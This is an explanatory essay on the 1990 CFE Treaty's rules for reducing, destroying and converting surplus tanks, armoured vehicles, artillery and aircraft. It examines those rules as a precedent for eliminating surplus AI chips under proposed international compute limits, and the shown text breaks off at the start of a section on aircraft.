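# The CFE Treaty's weapons reductions as a precedent for eliminating surplus AI chips

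## What the treaty limited and why it is compared with AI chips

The Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE Treaty) is an arms-control agreement that 22 states signed in Paris on 19 November 1990, as the Cold War ended. It capped the number of tanks, armoured vehicles, artillery pieces, combat aircraft and attack helicopters that these states could keep in Europe. A state above its cap had to get rid of the excess within 40 months, under foreign inspection. The parties applied the treaty provisionally from 17 July 1992.

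That duty to get rid of a surplus is why the treaty is compared with AI chips, the processors that train and run AI models. Researchers have proposed international limits on who may hold these chips and where. If a limit is lower than what companies and states already own, someone has to decide what to do with the surplus, as the CFE parties did with 47,579 weapons.

### Two groups, five kinds of weapon

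The preamble to the *Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe* (1990) commits the parties to a stable balance of forces at lower levels, and to removing the capability for surprise attack and large-scale offensives. These aims responded to the numerical advantage of the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led alliance. The US Congressional Budget Office, whose memorandum on the treaty appears in *CFE Treaty Called "Some Reasonable and Decent Fences"*, estimated that in 1988 the Pact's ground forces in central Europe outweighed NATO's by about 1.5 to 1, even after an adjustment for quality. The negotiators also discussed limits on US and Soviet troops but dropped them in the final round, leaving a treaty that limited equipment.

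The treaty sorts its parties into two groups according to which older alliance treaty each had signed. Six had signed the 1955 Treaty of Warsaw: Bulgaria, Czechoslovakia, Hungary, Poland, Romania and the Soviet Union. The other sixteen were the members of NATO. Because the groups were based on these earlier signatures, they remained in place after the Warsaw Pact ended as a military alliance in 1991. East Germany had belonged to the Pact during the talks, but German unification moved its weapons into NATO's total just before the signing.

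The Soviet Union then broke up, and eight of its successors became treaty states: Russia, Ukraine, Belarus, Moldova, Georgia, Armenia, Azerbaijan and Kazakhstan. According to *Reduction Years*, a chapter from a history of how the parties carried out the treaty, the NATO states could not ratify until these successors had acknowledged their share of the Soviet cuts. At Tashkent on 15 May 1992, the successors agreed on how to divide the equipment.

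The limits applied only within the area of application, which was the parties' land territory in Europe from the Atlantic to the Urals, including islands as remote as the Azores and Franz Josef Land. Part of Turkey and all of North America and Soviet Asia lay outside this area, so an American tank in Germany no longer counted toward the limits once it was moved to Texas.

The treaty limited five classes of weapon, known as treaty-limited equipment, and defined each in detail. A battle tank had to weigh at least 16.5 tonnes without its load and carry a gun of at least 75 millimetres that could rotate 360 degrees. Armoured combat vehicles included personnel carriers, infantry fighting vehicles and a class of lighter vehicles with heavy guns. Artillery, including mortars, had to have a calibre of at least 100 millimetres. Combat aircraft excluded primary trainers, and an attack helicopter needed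 guided weapons with an integrated aiming system. Exemptions covered, among other things, museum pieces, items used only for research and development, and weapons awaiting export.

Each group received the same ceilings. *Reduction Years* gives the position at signature, with the former East German weapons on NATO's side:

| Class | NATO group held | Eastern group held | Ceiling for each group | NATO group to reduce | Eastern group to reduce |
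|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battle tanks | 25,091 | 33,191 | 20,000 | 5,949 | 13,191 |
| Armoured combat vehicles | 34,453 | 42,949 | 30,000 | 4,631 | 12,949 |
| Artillery | 20,620 | 26,953 | 20,000 | 2,334 | 6,953 |
| Combat aircraft | 5,939 | 8,372 | 6,800 | 0 | 1,572 |
| Attack helicopters | 1,736 | 1,701 | 2,000 | 0 | 0 |
| All classes | 87,839 | 113,166 | 78,800 | 12,914 | 34,665 |

The table shows larger NATO cuts than subtracting the treaty's ceilings from NATO's holdings would give (5,949 tanks rather than 5,091, for instance), because the NATO states set national ceilings that added up to less than the treaty allowed the group. Most of the 12,914 items they agreed to cut were East German. The Congressional Budget Office put NATO's cuts excluding those weapons at 3,615 tanks and 118 artillery pieces, about 6 percent of its arsenal, compared with more than 30 percent for the Warsaw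 Pact.

Equal ceilings required very unequal cuts. *Reduction Years* treats the Eastern group's acceptance of this as instrumental to the agreement. Another rule limited any single state to roughly a third of the two groups' combined total, which for tanks meant 13,300. This prevented the Soviet Union from filling its group's entire allowance by itself.

### What a state owed

In the treaty, "reduction" means removing an item from a state's count by one of the methods the text allows, mainly destruction. The parties could reach their ceilings only through reduction. An item left the count only when the state had carried out the prescribed procedure and notified the others, so putting a tank in storage did not lower the count.

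The number of items that a state had to reduce in each class was its reduction liability. The treaty sets a minimum for it:

reduction liability ≥ (holdings at signature or at entry into force, whichever is greater) − (the state's notified ceiling)

Because reductions were calculated from a state's holdings at signature or at entry into force, "whichever is greater", a state could not reduce its obligation by selling equipment between the two dates. Suppose a state declared 1,000 tanks at signature, sold 200 before the treaty entered into force, and had a ceiling of 700. It had to make 300 reductions, not 100. It could lower that figure only if other members of its group took on the difference, either as extra tanks within their own ceilings or as extra reductions. A state also could not import scrap to destroy in place of its real arsenal, because every item it reduced had to come from equipment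 declared present in the area at signature.

The treaty depended on each party declaring its weapons honestly. According to the Congressional Budget Office, some NATO officials at first suspected that the Soviet Union had understated its holdings by as many as 40,000 weapons, but within three months revised US intelligence estimates differed from the Soviet figures by 2,000 to 3,000. Such disputes went to the Joint Consultative Group in Vienna, where every party was represented. The group handled compliance questions and ambiguities in the text, updated the lists of weapon types, and could approve new methods of reduction. It decided by consensus, so any party could block a decision by objecting.

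### Why chips come into it

Earlier work on AI governance has also drawn on arms control, but mostly on agreements other than the CFE Treaty. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) concluded that, with some preparation, the main difficulties of using hardware to check rules on AI training would be ones that nuclear inspectors had managed before. The speaker in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* pointed to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, the bans on biological and chemical weapons, and the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer.

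AMC Insights (2026) drew lessons from a dataset of past treaties. In that dataset, only bilateral treaties ban interference with another state's satellites and sensors or concealment from them. The CFE Treaty contains both bans and had 22 signatories, so the dataset seems either to omit it or to treat it as a deal between two blocs.

No published chip proposal is known to take its elimination rules from the CFE Treaty, and no agreement in force is known to require the destruction of AI chips. The comparison is therefore analysis and needs justifying. The case for it is that the CFE Treaty covered large numbers of conventional weapons, spread over many sites and countries, and let their owners keep them up to a limit. A total ban gives less guidance on eliminating a surplus, because it never requires anyone to separate a permitted item from an identical surplus one.

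An AI accelerator, or AI chip, is a processor built for the parallel arithmetic of training and running AI models. Nvidia's H100 is the usual example; others include Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium series. In its work on chip costs, the research organisation Epoch AI lists an accelerator's parts as a logic die that does the arithmetic, high-bandwidth memory, the packaging that joins the two, and a substrate and board. The boards go into servers with ordinary host processors, and network switches connect the servers into a cluster, which may fill a building with its own power supply and cooling. The size of the largest single site in Epoch AI's data rose from about 80,000 H100-equivalents in August 2024 to about 760,000, at Meta's Prometheus, in May 2026.

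The H100-equivalent is the nearest thing the field has to a common unit. As Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* defines it:

H100-equivalents = number of chips × (peak 8-bit operations per second of the chip ÷ peak 8-bit operations per second of an H100)

The reference figure for the H100 is 1,979 trillion operations per second, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*. Google's TPUv7 performs about 2.3 times as many, so a million TPUv7s equal about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) equates about 1.5 of Amazon's Trainium2 chips with one H100.

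These figures come from specification sheets, and Epoch AI calls the unit an imperfect proxy for real performance. Memory and the links between chips also affect performance, and the choice of measure can considerably change the measured growth. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year on the 8-bit measure, while capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold.

If an agreement allowed a country 3 million H100-equivalents and the country held 5 million, the 2 million above the cap would be surplus, and the country would have something very like a reduction liability. It could meet this obligation by eliminating 2 million H100s, about 870,000 TPUv7s, or 3 million Trainium2s. A limit on where chips may be located produces a slightly different kind of surplus. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher,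 Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would prohibit clusters of more than 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored facilities, which are declared data centres where an outside body can check which chips are present and how they are used. The country could move the affected chips into a monitored facility if there is room and the agreement permits that many chips in total. Otherwise, it would have to eliminate them.

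The CFE precedent raises three questions about eliminating surplus AI chips. Which methods would make a chip unusable in a way an inspector could confirm? Over what period could owners reasonably carry them out? Could owners convert chips to a permitted use instead of destroying them, as happened with some tanks and armoured vehicles under the CFE Treaty?

### How a chip differs from a tank

The treaty's answers were answers about tanks, and a chip is a very different object.

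A tank weighs at least 16.5 tonnes, while a chip is small enough to carry by hand. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* gives the release price of an H100 as $34,000. Size matters most for detection. In notes to a draft chip treaty on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the drafters judge that a data centre of 100,000 H100-equivalents would be hard to hide because of its footprint and power draw. They are unsure about sites with 1,000 chips, and expect real difficulty in detecting sites with fewer than 100. These are judgements, not test results, but it is hard to dispute that smaller sites are easier to hide.

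AI chips also differ from the treaty's weapons in who owns them. The weapons belonged overwhelmingly to states, which could order their armies to give them up. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's estimate. The firms that build the leading models mostly rent, and virtually all the capacity that OpenAI and Anthropic use belongs to their cloud partners. A government that accepted a chip ceiling would therefore be promising to dispose of private companies' property. Epoch AI also calculates that 72 percent of AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China. Equal ceilings would require most cuts to come from the United States, much as the CFE ceilings required most to come from the Eastern side.

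A surplus tank has little civilian value beyond its scrap and engine, but a surplus AI chip may be in use to answer customers' questions or generate images when the agreement takes effect. The same chip can be switched to a prohibited training run that same day. Destroying it would deprive its owner of a working asset, while leaving it intact would preserve whatever capability the limit was meant to remove.

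Chips also age much faster than tanks. Armies keep tanks for decades, and the CFE ceilings counted old and new tanks alike, so a state could meet its liability by giving up the worst of its stock. A ceiling in H100-equivalents would give far less credit for giving up the worst chips. By You and colleagues' figures, Amazon's first-generation Trainium has about a quarter of the computing power of Trainium2, and about six of them equal one H100-equivalent. Epoch AI found that for leading chips the median time from release to the last frontier model trained on them was 3.9 years, with individual designs ranging from 2.3 to 4.5. The CFE reduction period lasted 40 months, or about 3.3 years.

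## 1990: What counted as destroying a weapon

Before a destroyed tank could count toward a country's reductions, the CFE parties had to agree on what makes a weapon permanently unusable. They did so in the treaty's *Protocol on Procedures Governing the Reduction of Conventional Armaments and Equipment*. Its first seven sections cover destruction, starting with a few general rules and then giving instructions detailed enough for a worker with a cutting torch to follow.

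Article VIII of the *Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe* recognised only the procedures in this protocol and four related ones. A tank that an army deliberately wrecked by any other method still counted as a tank.

### The general rules

Unless the protocol provided otherwise, a state had to treat each item in a way that prevented its "further use or restoration for military purposes". Preventing restoration was the demanding part. Seizing a tank's engine would stop the tank from fighting, but it would not have been enough, because a workshop could fit another engine. The *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Protocol*, a commentary that records some of the negotiators' reasons, calls this provision critical. The provision gave the parties a general legal standard to use when they disagreed about whether a state had followed the detailed steps.

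States chose their own tools. According to the commentary, for example, a crew could use plastic explosive or TNT, as long as the item ended up in the required condition. States could also choose any of the listed procedures for each item, provided they carried it out properly, so an inspector could not require them to cut a tank they preferred to crush.

The protocol also let states remove and reuse any part that it did not mark for destruction, and dispose of the debris. *Reductions*, a chapter in the US On-Site Inspection Agency's history of the treaty, gives communication systems as an example of what a state could salvage. Engines and tracks are not on the list of parts that had to be destroyed either, so an army could have stripped them from a thousand surplus tanks and used them as spares for the tanks it kept.

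This salvage right probably did little to weaken the treaty. It did not cover the hull, turret or gun, and an army cannot make a tank from engines and radios without them. If an army had bought new hulls and guns and built tanks around its salvaged engines, those tanks would have counted against its ceiling like any others in the area.

### What had to arrive at the reduction site

States destroyed nearly all items at reduction sites, notified places where they could not refuse inspectors. Each item had to arrive with a minimum set of parts. SIPRI's *Verification of the CFE Treaty* counts five methods of destruction across the treaty, though no class of weapon was eligible for all five:

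| Class | Parts that had to arrive | Permitted methods of destruction |
|---|---|---|
| Battle tanks | Hull, turret and main gun | Severing, explosive demolition, deformation, smashing |
| Armoured combat vehicles | Hull, turret and main gun, if any | Severing, explosive demolition, smashing |
| Artillery | For guns: tube, breech system, cradle and any trails. For mortars: tube and base plate. For rocket launchers: launch tubes or rails and their bases. For self-propelled pieces: also the hull and any turret | Severing, explosive demolition; deformation for rocket launchers and for mortars that were not self-propelled; smashing for self-propelled guns and mortars |
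| Combat aircraft | Fuselage | Severing, deformation, use as a target drone |
| Attack helicopters | Fuselage, including the area where the transmission is mounted | Severing, explosive demolition, deformation |

For tanks and armoured vehicles, the main gun included its tube, its breech system, its trunnions (the pivots that let a gun tilt up and down) and the mounts that hold the trunnions. States could keep machine guns of less than 20 millimetres and the turret of any personnel carrier that had no heavier weapon.

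According to the *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Protocol*, the negotiators chose these parts because an item could not perform its military function once they were destroyed. Presenting the parts at the site gave inspectors physical access to every one. The negotiators also agreed that no state could keep a listed part, such as a turret, to build a new weapon.

The protocol adds that each item must be a "complete assembly". The commentary explains that the vehicle did not have to be intact. By that account, a tank with no engine would have qualified, but its hull, turret and gun had to arrive joined together.

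The rule that tanks had to arrive assembled made it much harder for a state to pass off scrap as a tank. Without it, a state could have gathered a derelict hull, a spare turret and a worn-out gun tube from old military depots, laid them out at a reduction site, and claimed they were a tank its workers had taken apart for transport. The state would have received credit for destroying a tank that did not exist, while keeping a working one in service.

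The explanation is in the commentary, however. The protocol has only the two words and the list of parts, so a state could reasonably argue that an assembly was complete if all its parts were in the same yard. This later led to disputes over disassembled tanks.

### One tank, cut by cut

Suppose a state chooses to destroy a T-55, a Soviet tank on the treaty's list, by what the protocol calls severing (cutting it apart). The procedure has seven steps.

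The crew first removes the special equipment that makes the on-board weapons work. This alone does no lasting damage, since the state may keep the equipment and could in principle refit it. The crew then removes the turret.

The workers next disable the gun at its breech, the rear end where the crew loads each round. A heavy steel frame called the breech ring surrounds the opening, and a breech block closes it before firing. The workers either weld the block to the ring in at least two places, so that nobody can open the breech to load it, or cut through at least one side of the ring along the cavity that holds the block, so that the ring can no longer hold the block against the force of a shot.

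They then cut the gun tube in two, no more than 100 millimetres from the breech ring. This leaves a long pipe without the end that connects it to the breech, whereas a cut near the muzzle would leave a shorter gun that might still fire.

The crew also severs one of the gun's two trunnions, or pivots, along with its mount in the turret. Cutting one is enough because the gun needs both. Cutting the mount stops the owner from installing another gun in the same turret.

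Workers next cut the hull roof, where the turret had turned on the rim of a round opening. They remove two sections of this rim, centred on the tank's front-to-back centreline. Each section must span at least 60 degrees and extend at least 200 millimetres outward from the opening. The two cuts remove at least a third of the rim, so a replacement turret would have no complete ring to turn on.

The last cuts immobilise the tank by removing the section of each side of the hull that contains the opening for the final drive, the gear that passes the engine's power to the track. Workers cut vertically and horizontally through the side plates, and diagonally through the deck or belly plates and the front or rear plates. This leaves a large hole in the armour on each side, so a spare final drive could not be fitted.

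The negotiators' stated aim was to remove a tank's most threatening capabilities: firepower, mobility and armour protection. Most of the steps deal with firepower. A good workshop could probably reverse some of them individually, for instance by grinding out a weld. Reversing all of them would require a new gun, a repaired turret and a hull rebuilt around the turret opening and both final drives, so the owner would have little reason to do it instead of building another tank.

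### Explosives, presses and wrecking balls

A state that did not want to cut its tanks had three alternatives.

For explosive demolition, the crew opens the hatches to vent the blast and places four charges. One goes inside the gun tube, level with the trunnions. A second goes against the outside of the hull, between the second and third road wheels (the third and fourth on a tank with six). The crew has to keep this charge away from welds and escape hatches, presumably because a blast there might only open a seam that a workshop could repair. A third goes inside the hull on the same side, offset from the outer one, and the last goes inside the turret by the gun mounting.

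The crew fires all four charges at once. The blast must crack and distort the hull and turret and split the gun tube. It must also tear the breech block from the tube, fuse it or deform it. Finally, it must leave the gun mount unable to carry a tube and destroy at least one road wheel station.

Deformation starts with almost the same work on the gun as severing does. The crew then crushes the hull and turret until each is at least 20 percent narrower. This replaces the cuts around the turret opening and the final drives. Crushing damages individual parts less precisely than cutting, but it bends the whole structure out of the shape that the other parts were made to fit.

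Smashing is the crudest method, and its procedure includes no measurements. The crew repeatedly drops a heavy steel wrecking ball, "or the equivalent", on the hull and turret until the hull has cracked in at least three separate places and the turret in at least one. The blows must also disable one trunnion and its mount and visibly deform the breech ring, and the gun tube must be visibly cracked or bent.

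All four procedures damage the gun's breech, tube and mounting. They differ more in how they disable the vehicle's movement. Severing removes the final drive openings and explosive demolition destroys a wheel station, but deformation and smashing require no specific damage to the drive or wheels and rely on the general destruction of the hull.

The evidence available to inspectors also differed by method. They could check severing with a tape measure, and deformation by comparing the hull's width with its known original width. For smashing, they had to count cracks and decide whether a bend was visible, which was harder if the owner had stopped at the third crack than if a wrecking ball had battered the tank for hours.

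### Artillery and lighter vehicles

The artillery rules show most clearly why the negotiators wanted several parts destroyed. Some guns have replaceable tubes. The *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Protocol* explains that if a state destroyed only the tube, it could mount a spare on the surviving breech and restore the weapon. The procedures therefore require damage to both the tube and the breech.

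To destroy a towed howitzer by cutting it up, a crew had to disable the breech and cut the tube within 100 millimetres of it, as on a tank. The crew also had to sever the left trunnion with its mounting area and cut the trails, the long legs that brace the gun against the ground, into two roughly equal parts. Mortars are simpler weapons, and a crew could destroy one just by bending the tube at about its middle and the base plate by at least 45 degrees.

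A crew that cut up a rocket launcher had to halve the launch tubes "in areas that are not assembly joints". Assembly joints are where the factory put two pieces together, so the owner could have reassembled a weapon cut there.

An ordinary tracked personnel carrier had no main gun, and the severing procedure for it covered only its special equipment and the final drive openings. On a wheeled vehicle, the crew cut out the areas where the front wheels' gearboxes were mounted, staying at least 100 millimetres away from the mountings. Infantry fighting vehicles, which carried a cannon, and more heavily armed vehicles also needed cuts to the gun and the turret opening. If the state used explosives, the crew had to shut the hatches, whereas on a tank it opened them. The explosion had to split open the sides and top of the hull, and closed hatches would hold in the pressure that split them.

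A state that destroyed an infantry fighting vehicle by smashing it had to crack the hull and turret, but the procedure required damage to the gun only on the more heavily armed class of vehicle. A crew could in theory have followed every step and left the infantry fighting vehicle's cannon working.

It is unclear whether the state could have kept that cannon. The gun is on the list of parts subject to reduction, but another rule lets a state dispose as it likes of parts that the procedures do not affect. The state could also have argued that following any listed procedure was enough. Another party could have replied that the procedure had to be carried out in accordance with the whole protocol, including the ban on restoring items for military use. The general standard exists for disputes like this, but applying it would not have been automatic, and the parties would have had to take the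 matter to the Joint Consultative Group in Vienna.

### Why the fuselage was enough

The rules for destroying a combat aircraft were much shorter than those for a tank, even though an aircraft is more complicated. A state had to bring only the fuselage to the destruction site and could keep the wings, engines, radar and everything else.

To sever an aircraft, workers cut the fuselage into three parts by removing the nose immediately in front of the cockpit and the tail in the area of the central wing section. Neither cut could follow an assembly joint. Any joint near a cut had to be in the piece that came off, so that the owner could not bolt a spare section to the remaining part.

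The alternative was to crush the whole fuselage until its height, width or length had shrunk by at least 30 percent. *Reductions* describes the fuselage as the critical component for destroying an aircraft, and says both methods gave inspectors specific criteria and tangible evidence.

Engineering explains much of this choice. The fuselage joins the other parts together, and without it, wings and engines don't make an aircraft. Politics also played a part. The *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Protocol* records that the wings stayed off the list because several states insisted on the right to salvage them. The list of parts therefore reflects the least damage that 22 governments could agree on, rather than a purely technical finding about the least damage that disables an aircraft.

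The helicopter rules followed similar reasoning. Workers cut off the tail, again with the assembly joint in the severed piece, and cut, fused or deformed at least two of the mounts that hold the transmission, which turns the rotor. They could instead use explosives of any type and number, provided the blast cut the fuselage in two through the transmission mounting area. The 30 percent threshold for crushing aircraft also applied to helicopters.

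A state could also destroy up to 200 of its combat aircraft by shooting them down as target drones, which left no fuselage at a reduction site to examine. The negotiators failed to agree on a right to inspect these shoot-downs, so they accepted the method only with the cap and extra paperwork. The state had to notify the others of the aircraft's type and where it was destroyed, and within 90 days it had to send documentary evidence, such as a report of the investigation. If anything remained ambiguous, the aircraft stayed in the count until the parties resolved the matter.

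### A fixed result and a free technique

For each procedure, the negotiators picked a few parts that the weapon needs and its owner cannot easily replace. They prescribed damage to those parts that would be visible to an inspector, and left most of the technique to the owner. According to *Reductions*, the protocol "dictated the results, not the particular technology used to achieve them".

This describes the cutting procedures well, since the protocol fixes where each cut goes but lets the crew use either a torch or a saw. It fits the demolition of tanks less well, because the protocol also prescribes where to put the charges. The negotiators may have wanted some assurance that the blast would work as expected. For the demolition of helicopters, the protocol specifies only the result.

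Houser (1990), in *Conventional Armed Forces in Europe*, a study for the US Department of Energy, reproduced NATO's draft of the destruction rules from April 1990, seven months before the signing. The draft already required the parties to prevent the weapons from being restored and let each state use whatever technology it thought necessary and dispose of what was left. The only method it named for tanks was cutting, and the details were still "to be developed". Inspectors would have confirmed and recorded the type and number of items, while the state destroying them had to ensure that they matched photographs and technical descriptions of the necessary components. The signed text instead listed the parts that had to arrive and required them to arrive as one assembly.

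Houser's study also helps explain why the damage had to be visible. He assumed that both alliances wanted the least intrusive inspections possible, would not favour costly solutions, and would not accept a long-term foreign presence. Inspectors who cannot live at the site cannot watch every cut, so they need evidence that will still be there when they return, such as a hull with a third of its turret ring missing. Hidden internal damage could have disabled a tank just as thoroughly, but each inspector would have had to witness the work or take the tank apart to confirm it.

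The rules depend on choosing the right parts to destroy. For tanks and guns, the negotiators could draw on long experience of how armies repair damaged equipment, including by keeping spare tubes. Anyone drafting similar rules for AI chips would have to start with the same choice, with much less experience to guide them.

### How the parties could add a method

States with many weapons to destroy worried that the listed procedures would prove burdensome. According to the *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Protocol*, some of these states proposed a way to add to the list.

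Once the treaty was in force, any party could propose another procedure. It had to send all the others the details in the same format as the existing procedures, which in effect meant specifying the steps and the required damage. The new procedure counted as a valid means of reduction only once the Joint Consultative Group approved it by consensus. The negotiators wanted this safeguard so that even an easier method would make the weapon impossible to restore.

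Approval gave every party the right to use the new method without another round of ratification. The states with large surpluses soon used this rule. On 11 May 1993, less than a year after provisional application began, the Joint Consultative Group (1993) approved additional procedures for destroying tanks and armoured combat vehicles.

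## 1990: Conversion, display and the other alternatives to destruction

A state did not have to destroy every surplus weapon. Section VIII of the *Protocol on Procedures Governing the Reduction of Conventional Armaments and Equipment* let it convert a limited number of tanks and armoured combat vehicles into civilian machines such as bulldozers and fire engines. Other sections let it put weapons on display, use them as targets or training aids, or count weapons lost in accidents toward its required reductions.

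The Soviet Union was the main supporter of conversion, according to the *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Protocol on Reduction*, the US commentary on these rules. It had thousands of vehicles to get rid of, and converting one into a bulldozer would leave it with something more valuable than scrap steel.

### Which vehicles, and for what work

Nine types of vehicle qualified for conversion. Six were tanks, namely the Soviet-designed T-54, T-55, T-62, T-64 and T-72 and the German Leopard 1. The other three were the BMP-1 infantry fighting vehicle and two wheeled personnel carriers, the BTR-60 and the OT-64. The list excluded the T-80, the newest Soviet tank that the treaty limited. It also excluded every American vehicle, so the United States could not use this option.

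The protocol also fixed what the vehicles could become. It lists 14 uses:

- general-purpose prime movers (heavy tractors)
- bulldozers
- fire-fighting vehicles
- cranes
- power unit vehicles
- vehicles for finely crushing minerals
- quarry vehicles
- rescue vehicles
- casualty evacuation vehicles
- transport vehicles
- oil rig vehicles
- vehicles for cleaning up oil and chemical spills
- tracked prime movers for breaking ice
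- environmental vehicles

Armies also use tractors, bulldozers, cranes and ambulances. According to the commentary, several of the listed machines could have military uses, but the negotiators clearly understood that they were for civilians only. The protocol is slightly narrower, because it bars states from placing converted vehicles in service with their "conventional armed forces". This leaves some room for argument about, for example, an interior ministry's troops.

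The Joint Consultative Group could change either list as a minor technical matter, without a formal amendment to the treaty.

### The quotas

Each state chose how many vehicles to convert, up to a quota based on the ceiling it had notified at signature:

tank quota = 5.7 percent of the tank ceiling (at most 750), or 150 if that is greater

armoured vehicle quota = 15 percent of the armoured vehicle ceiling (at most 3,000), or 150 if that is greater

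*Article VI*, a part of the US commentary that also covers Articles VII and VIII, gives every state's ceilings. They produce these quotas, with fractions rounded down:

| State | Tank ceiling | 5.7 percent | Tank quota | Armoured vehicle ceiling | 15 percent | Armoured vehicle quota |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union | 13,150 | 749 | 749 | 20,000 | 3,000 | 3,000 |
| Germany | 4,166 | 237 | 237 | 3,446 | 516 | 516 |
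| Poland | 1,730 | 98 | 150 | 2,150 | 322 | 322 |
| Hungary | 835 | 47 | 150 | 1,700 | 255 | 255 |
| Norway | 170 | 9 | 150 | 225 | 33 | 150 |

The caps match the percentage limits for the Soviet Union. For tanks, 5.7 percent of the Soviet ceiling of 13,150 is 749.55, and the cap was 750. For armoured vehicles, 15 percent of 20,000 is exactly the cap of 3,000. No other state came near either cap, so at the 1990 ceilings the caps added no restriction beyond the percentages. The negotiators most likely agreed on 750 tanks and 3,000 armoured vehicles for the Soviet Union and then worked out percentages to give those numbers, since an odd figure like 5.7 percent is hard to explain otherwise.

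The floor of 150 was generous to small states. Norway, for example, could have converted almost as many tanks as it was entitled to keep, provided it had that many surplus tanks of an eligible type.

Section VIII has no rule for dividing a quota if a state breaks up, and the Soviet Union had broken up by the time the parties began applying the treaty.

### What workers cut off first

Before conversion, a crew had to disable the vehicle at a reduction site. For a tank, the crew first removed the turret and disabled the gun, as in destruction by cutting.

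Workers cut away the hull's top armour between the glacis, the sloping plate at the front, and the middle of the turret opening. They also removed at least the upper third of the glacis, and the adjacent side armour to a depth of at least 200 millimetres (100 on a T-64 or T-72). This removed the front half of the rim on which a turret would turn, along with much of the protection around the driver.

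A converted tank still had to move, so the negotiators did not require damage to its final drive openings. Instead, they required more of its armour to be removed.

Workers removed the roof over the part of an armoured vehicle where soldiers sat. If the engine was at the back, as in the BTR-60, they removed the top armour from the glacis to the engine compartment. If it was at the front, as in the BMP-1, they removed the top armour from the engine compartment to the rear. In both cases they also cut down the adjoining side armour to at least 300 millimetres below the top of the crew compartment. On infantry fighting vehicles, they also removed the turrets and disabled the guns.

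### Credit for a half-finished conversion

A vehicle counted as reduced once the crew had finished these cuts and the state had notified the other parties, even if it had not yet been turned into a bulldozer or a crane. According to the *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Protocol on Reduction*, the Soviet Union argued for this early credit to make it easier to meet its liability within the 40-month reduction period.

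The rule helped more with armoured vehicles than with tanks. As *Article VI* explains, a state had to finish converting its tanks by the end of month 40, so early credit could help only with the interim targets. A state also had to make the cuts to its armoured vehicles by month 40, but it had until month 64 to finish converting them.

Because credit came early, a state could make the required cuts and then leave thousands of hulls with working engines in a yard indefinitely. To address this risk, the protocol required the state to keep reporting the vehicles in its regular exchanges of information until it had completed the conversion and notified the other states. The vehicles no longer counted against the ceiling during this time. If the state abandoned a conversion, it had to destroy the vehicle by one of the ordinary methods, within the same deadlines. For a tank that its owner chose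 to cut up, most of the remaining work would have been on the final drives.

A state had to give at least 15 days' notice of a conversion, stating the number and types of vehicles, the dates and the intended use. Inspectors could then watch the first stage, the disabling cuts, and the state could not refuse the inspection. They had no right to watch the conversion work that followed, but they could examine the finished vehicles to confirm their civilian purpose.

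A state had to accept only ten inspections of finished vehicles a year, so inspectors could have checked only a small share of the 3,749 vehicles that the Soviet Union was entitled to convert, unless it presented them in large batches. But by then inspectors had already had the chance to confirm that each vehicle had lost its gun and part of its armour. They might miss a converted tractor being used by an army, which was a breach of the treaty but much less serious than a hidden tank.

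### Why the negotiators capped conversion

The commentary gives no reason for the cap on conversion, so the reason has to be inferred.

A converted tank kept most of its hull, its engine and its tracks. The cuts made it very hard to turn back into a tank, but an army could still use it to tow a gun or clear an obstacle. A few hundred such vehicles would make little military difference, but without a cap, a state could have kept its entire surplus in this form. The close match with the Soviet ceilings suggests that bargaining also influenced the final numbers, which let the other parties accept the Soviet request without making conversion the main method of reduction.

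It made sense to require the cuts first because states received credit before they finished converting a vehicle. Once a state had its credit, it had less reason to pay for the remaining work, so the other parties needed the vehicle to be useless as a weapon even if the work stopped there. A promise of civilian use could not have ensured that. Relying on an owner's promise to switch surplus AI chips to permitted work would present a similar problem.

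### Display, targets, training and accidents

The protocol's other alternatives had smaller limits, most of them again percentages of the state's notified ceiling for the class:

| Route | Weapons | Limit for each state | Required work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static display | All five classes | 1 percent of the ceiling, or 8 items if greater | Disable the fuel tanks; remove the engine and transmission and damage their mounts, or fill the engine compartment with concrete or resin; fix large guns in place and fill other weapons |
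| Ground targets | Tanks, armoured combat vehicles, self-propelled artillery | 2.5 percent of the ceiling for tanks and for armoured vehicles; 50 artillery pieces | Disable the breech, sever one gun pivot and cut out the final drive openings, or the front gearbox areas on wheeled vehicles |
| Ground instruction | Combat aircraft, attack helicopters | 5 percent of the ceiling | For aircraft, one of three disabling procedures; for helicopters, cut off the tail |
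| Target drones | Combat aircraft | 200 aircraft | Shoot the aircraft down in flight |
| Accidents | All five classes | 1.5 percent of the ceiling | Notify the others within 7 days and send evidence within 90 |

The required damage depended on the intended use. A tank on a firing range does not need to drive, so workers cut out its final drive openings, as they would when destroying it. A museum piece has to look intact, so workers filled it with concrete or damaged mounts that visitors would not see.

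A state could disable aircraft in technical schools by cutting the fuselage in two, or by removing the engines and disabling the fuel tanks. The last option was to strip out the weapons, remove the tail fin, damage the fin's mounting and fill every fuel tank but one. This option would probably have let students run an engine on an aircraft that could not fly.

On top of its display quota, each state could keep two items of every existing type in working order for museum display. Weapons already used as exhibits, targets or training aids before the signing did not count against these limits.

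Equipment destroyed by accident counted toward the required reductions even if the accident happened between the signing and the treaty's entry into force. The *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Protocol on Reduction* notes that no other reductions carried out in that period counted. It adds that many aircraft are lost at sea, so the negotiators did not insist on photographs as evidence.

Even with these allowances, destruction remained the main method for tanks. If every member of the Eastern group had used conversion, display, ground targets and accidents to the limit, these routes would have covered about 2,500 tanks under the 1990 ceilings, or 19 percent of the 13,191 that the group had to reduce. They could have covered about 6,000 of the 12,949 armoured combat vehicles it had to reduce, or 46 percent, mostly because the conversion quota was larger.

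### Removing the weapons instead of cutting the airframe

Some aircraft and helicopters could leave the count without structural damage.

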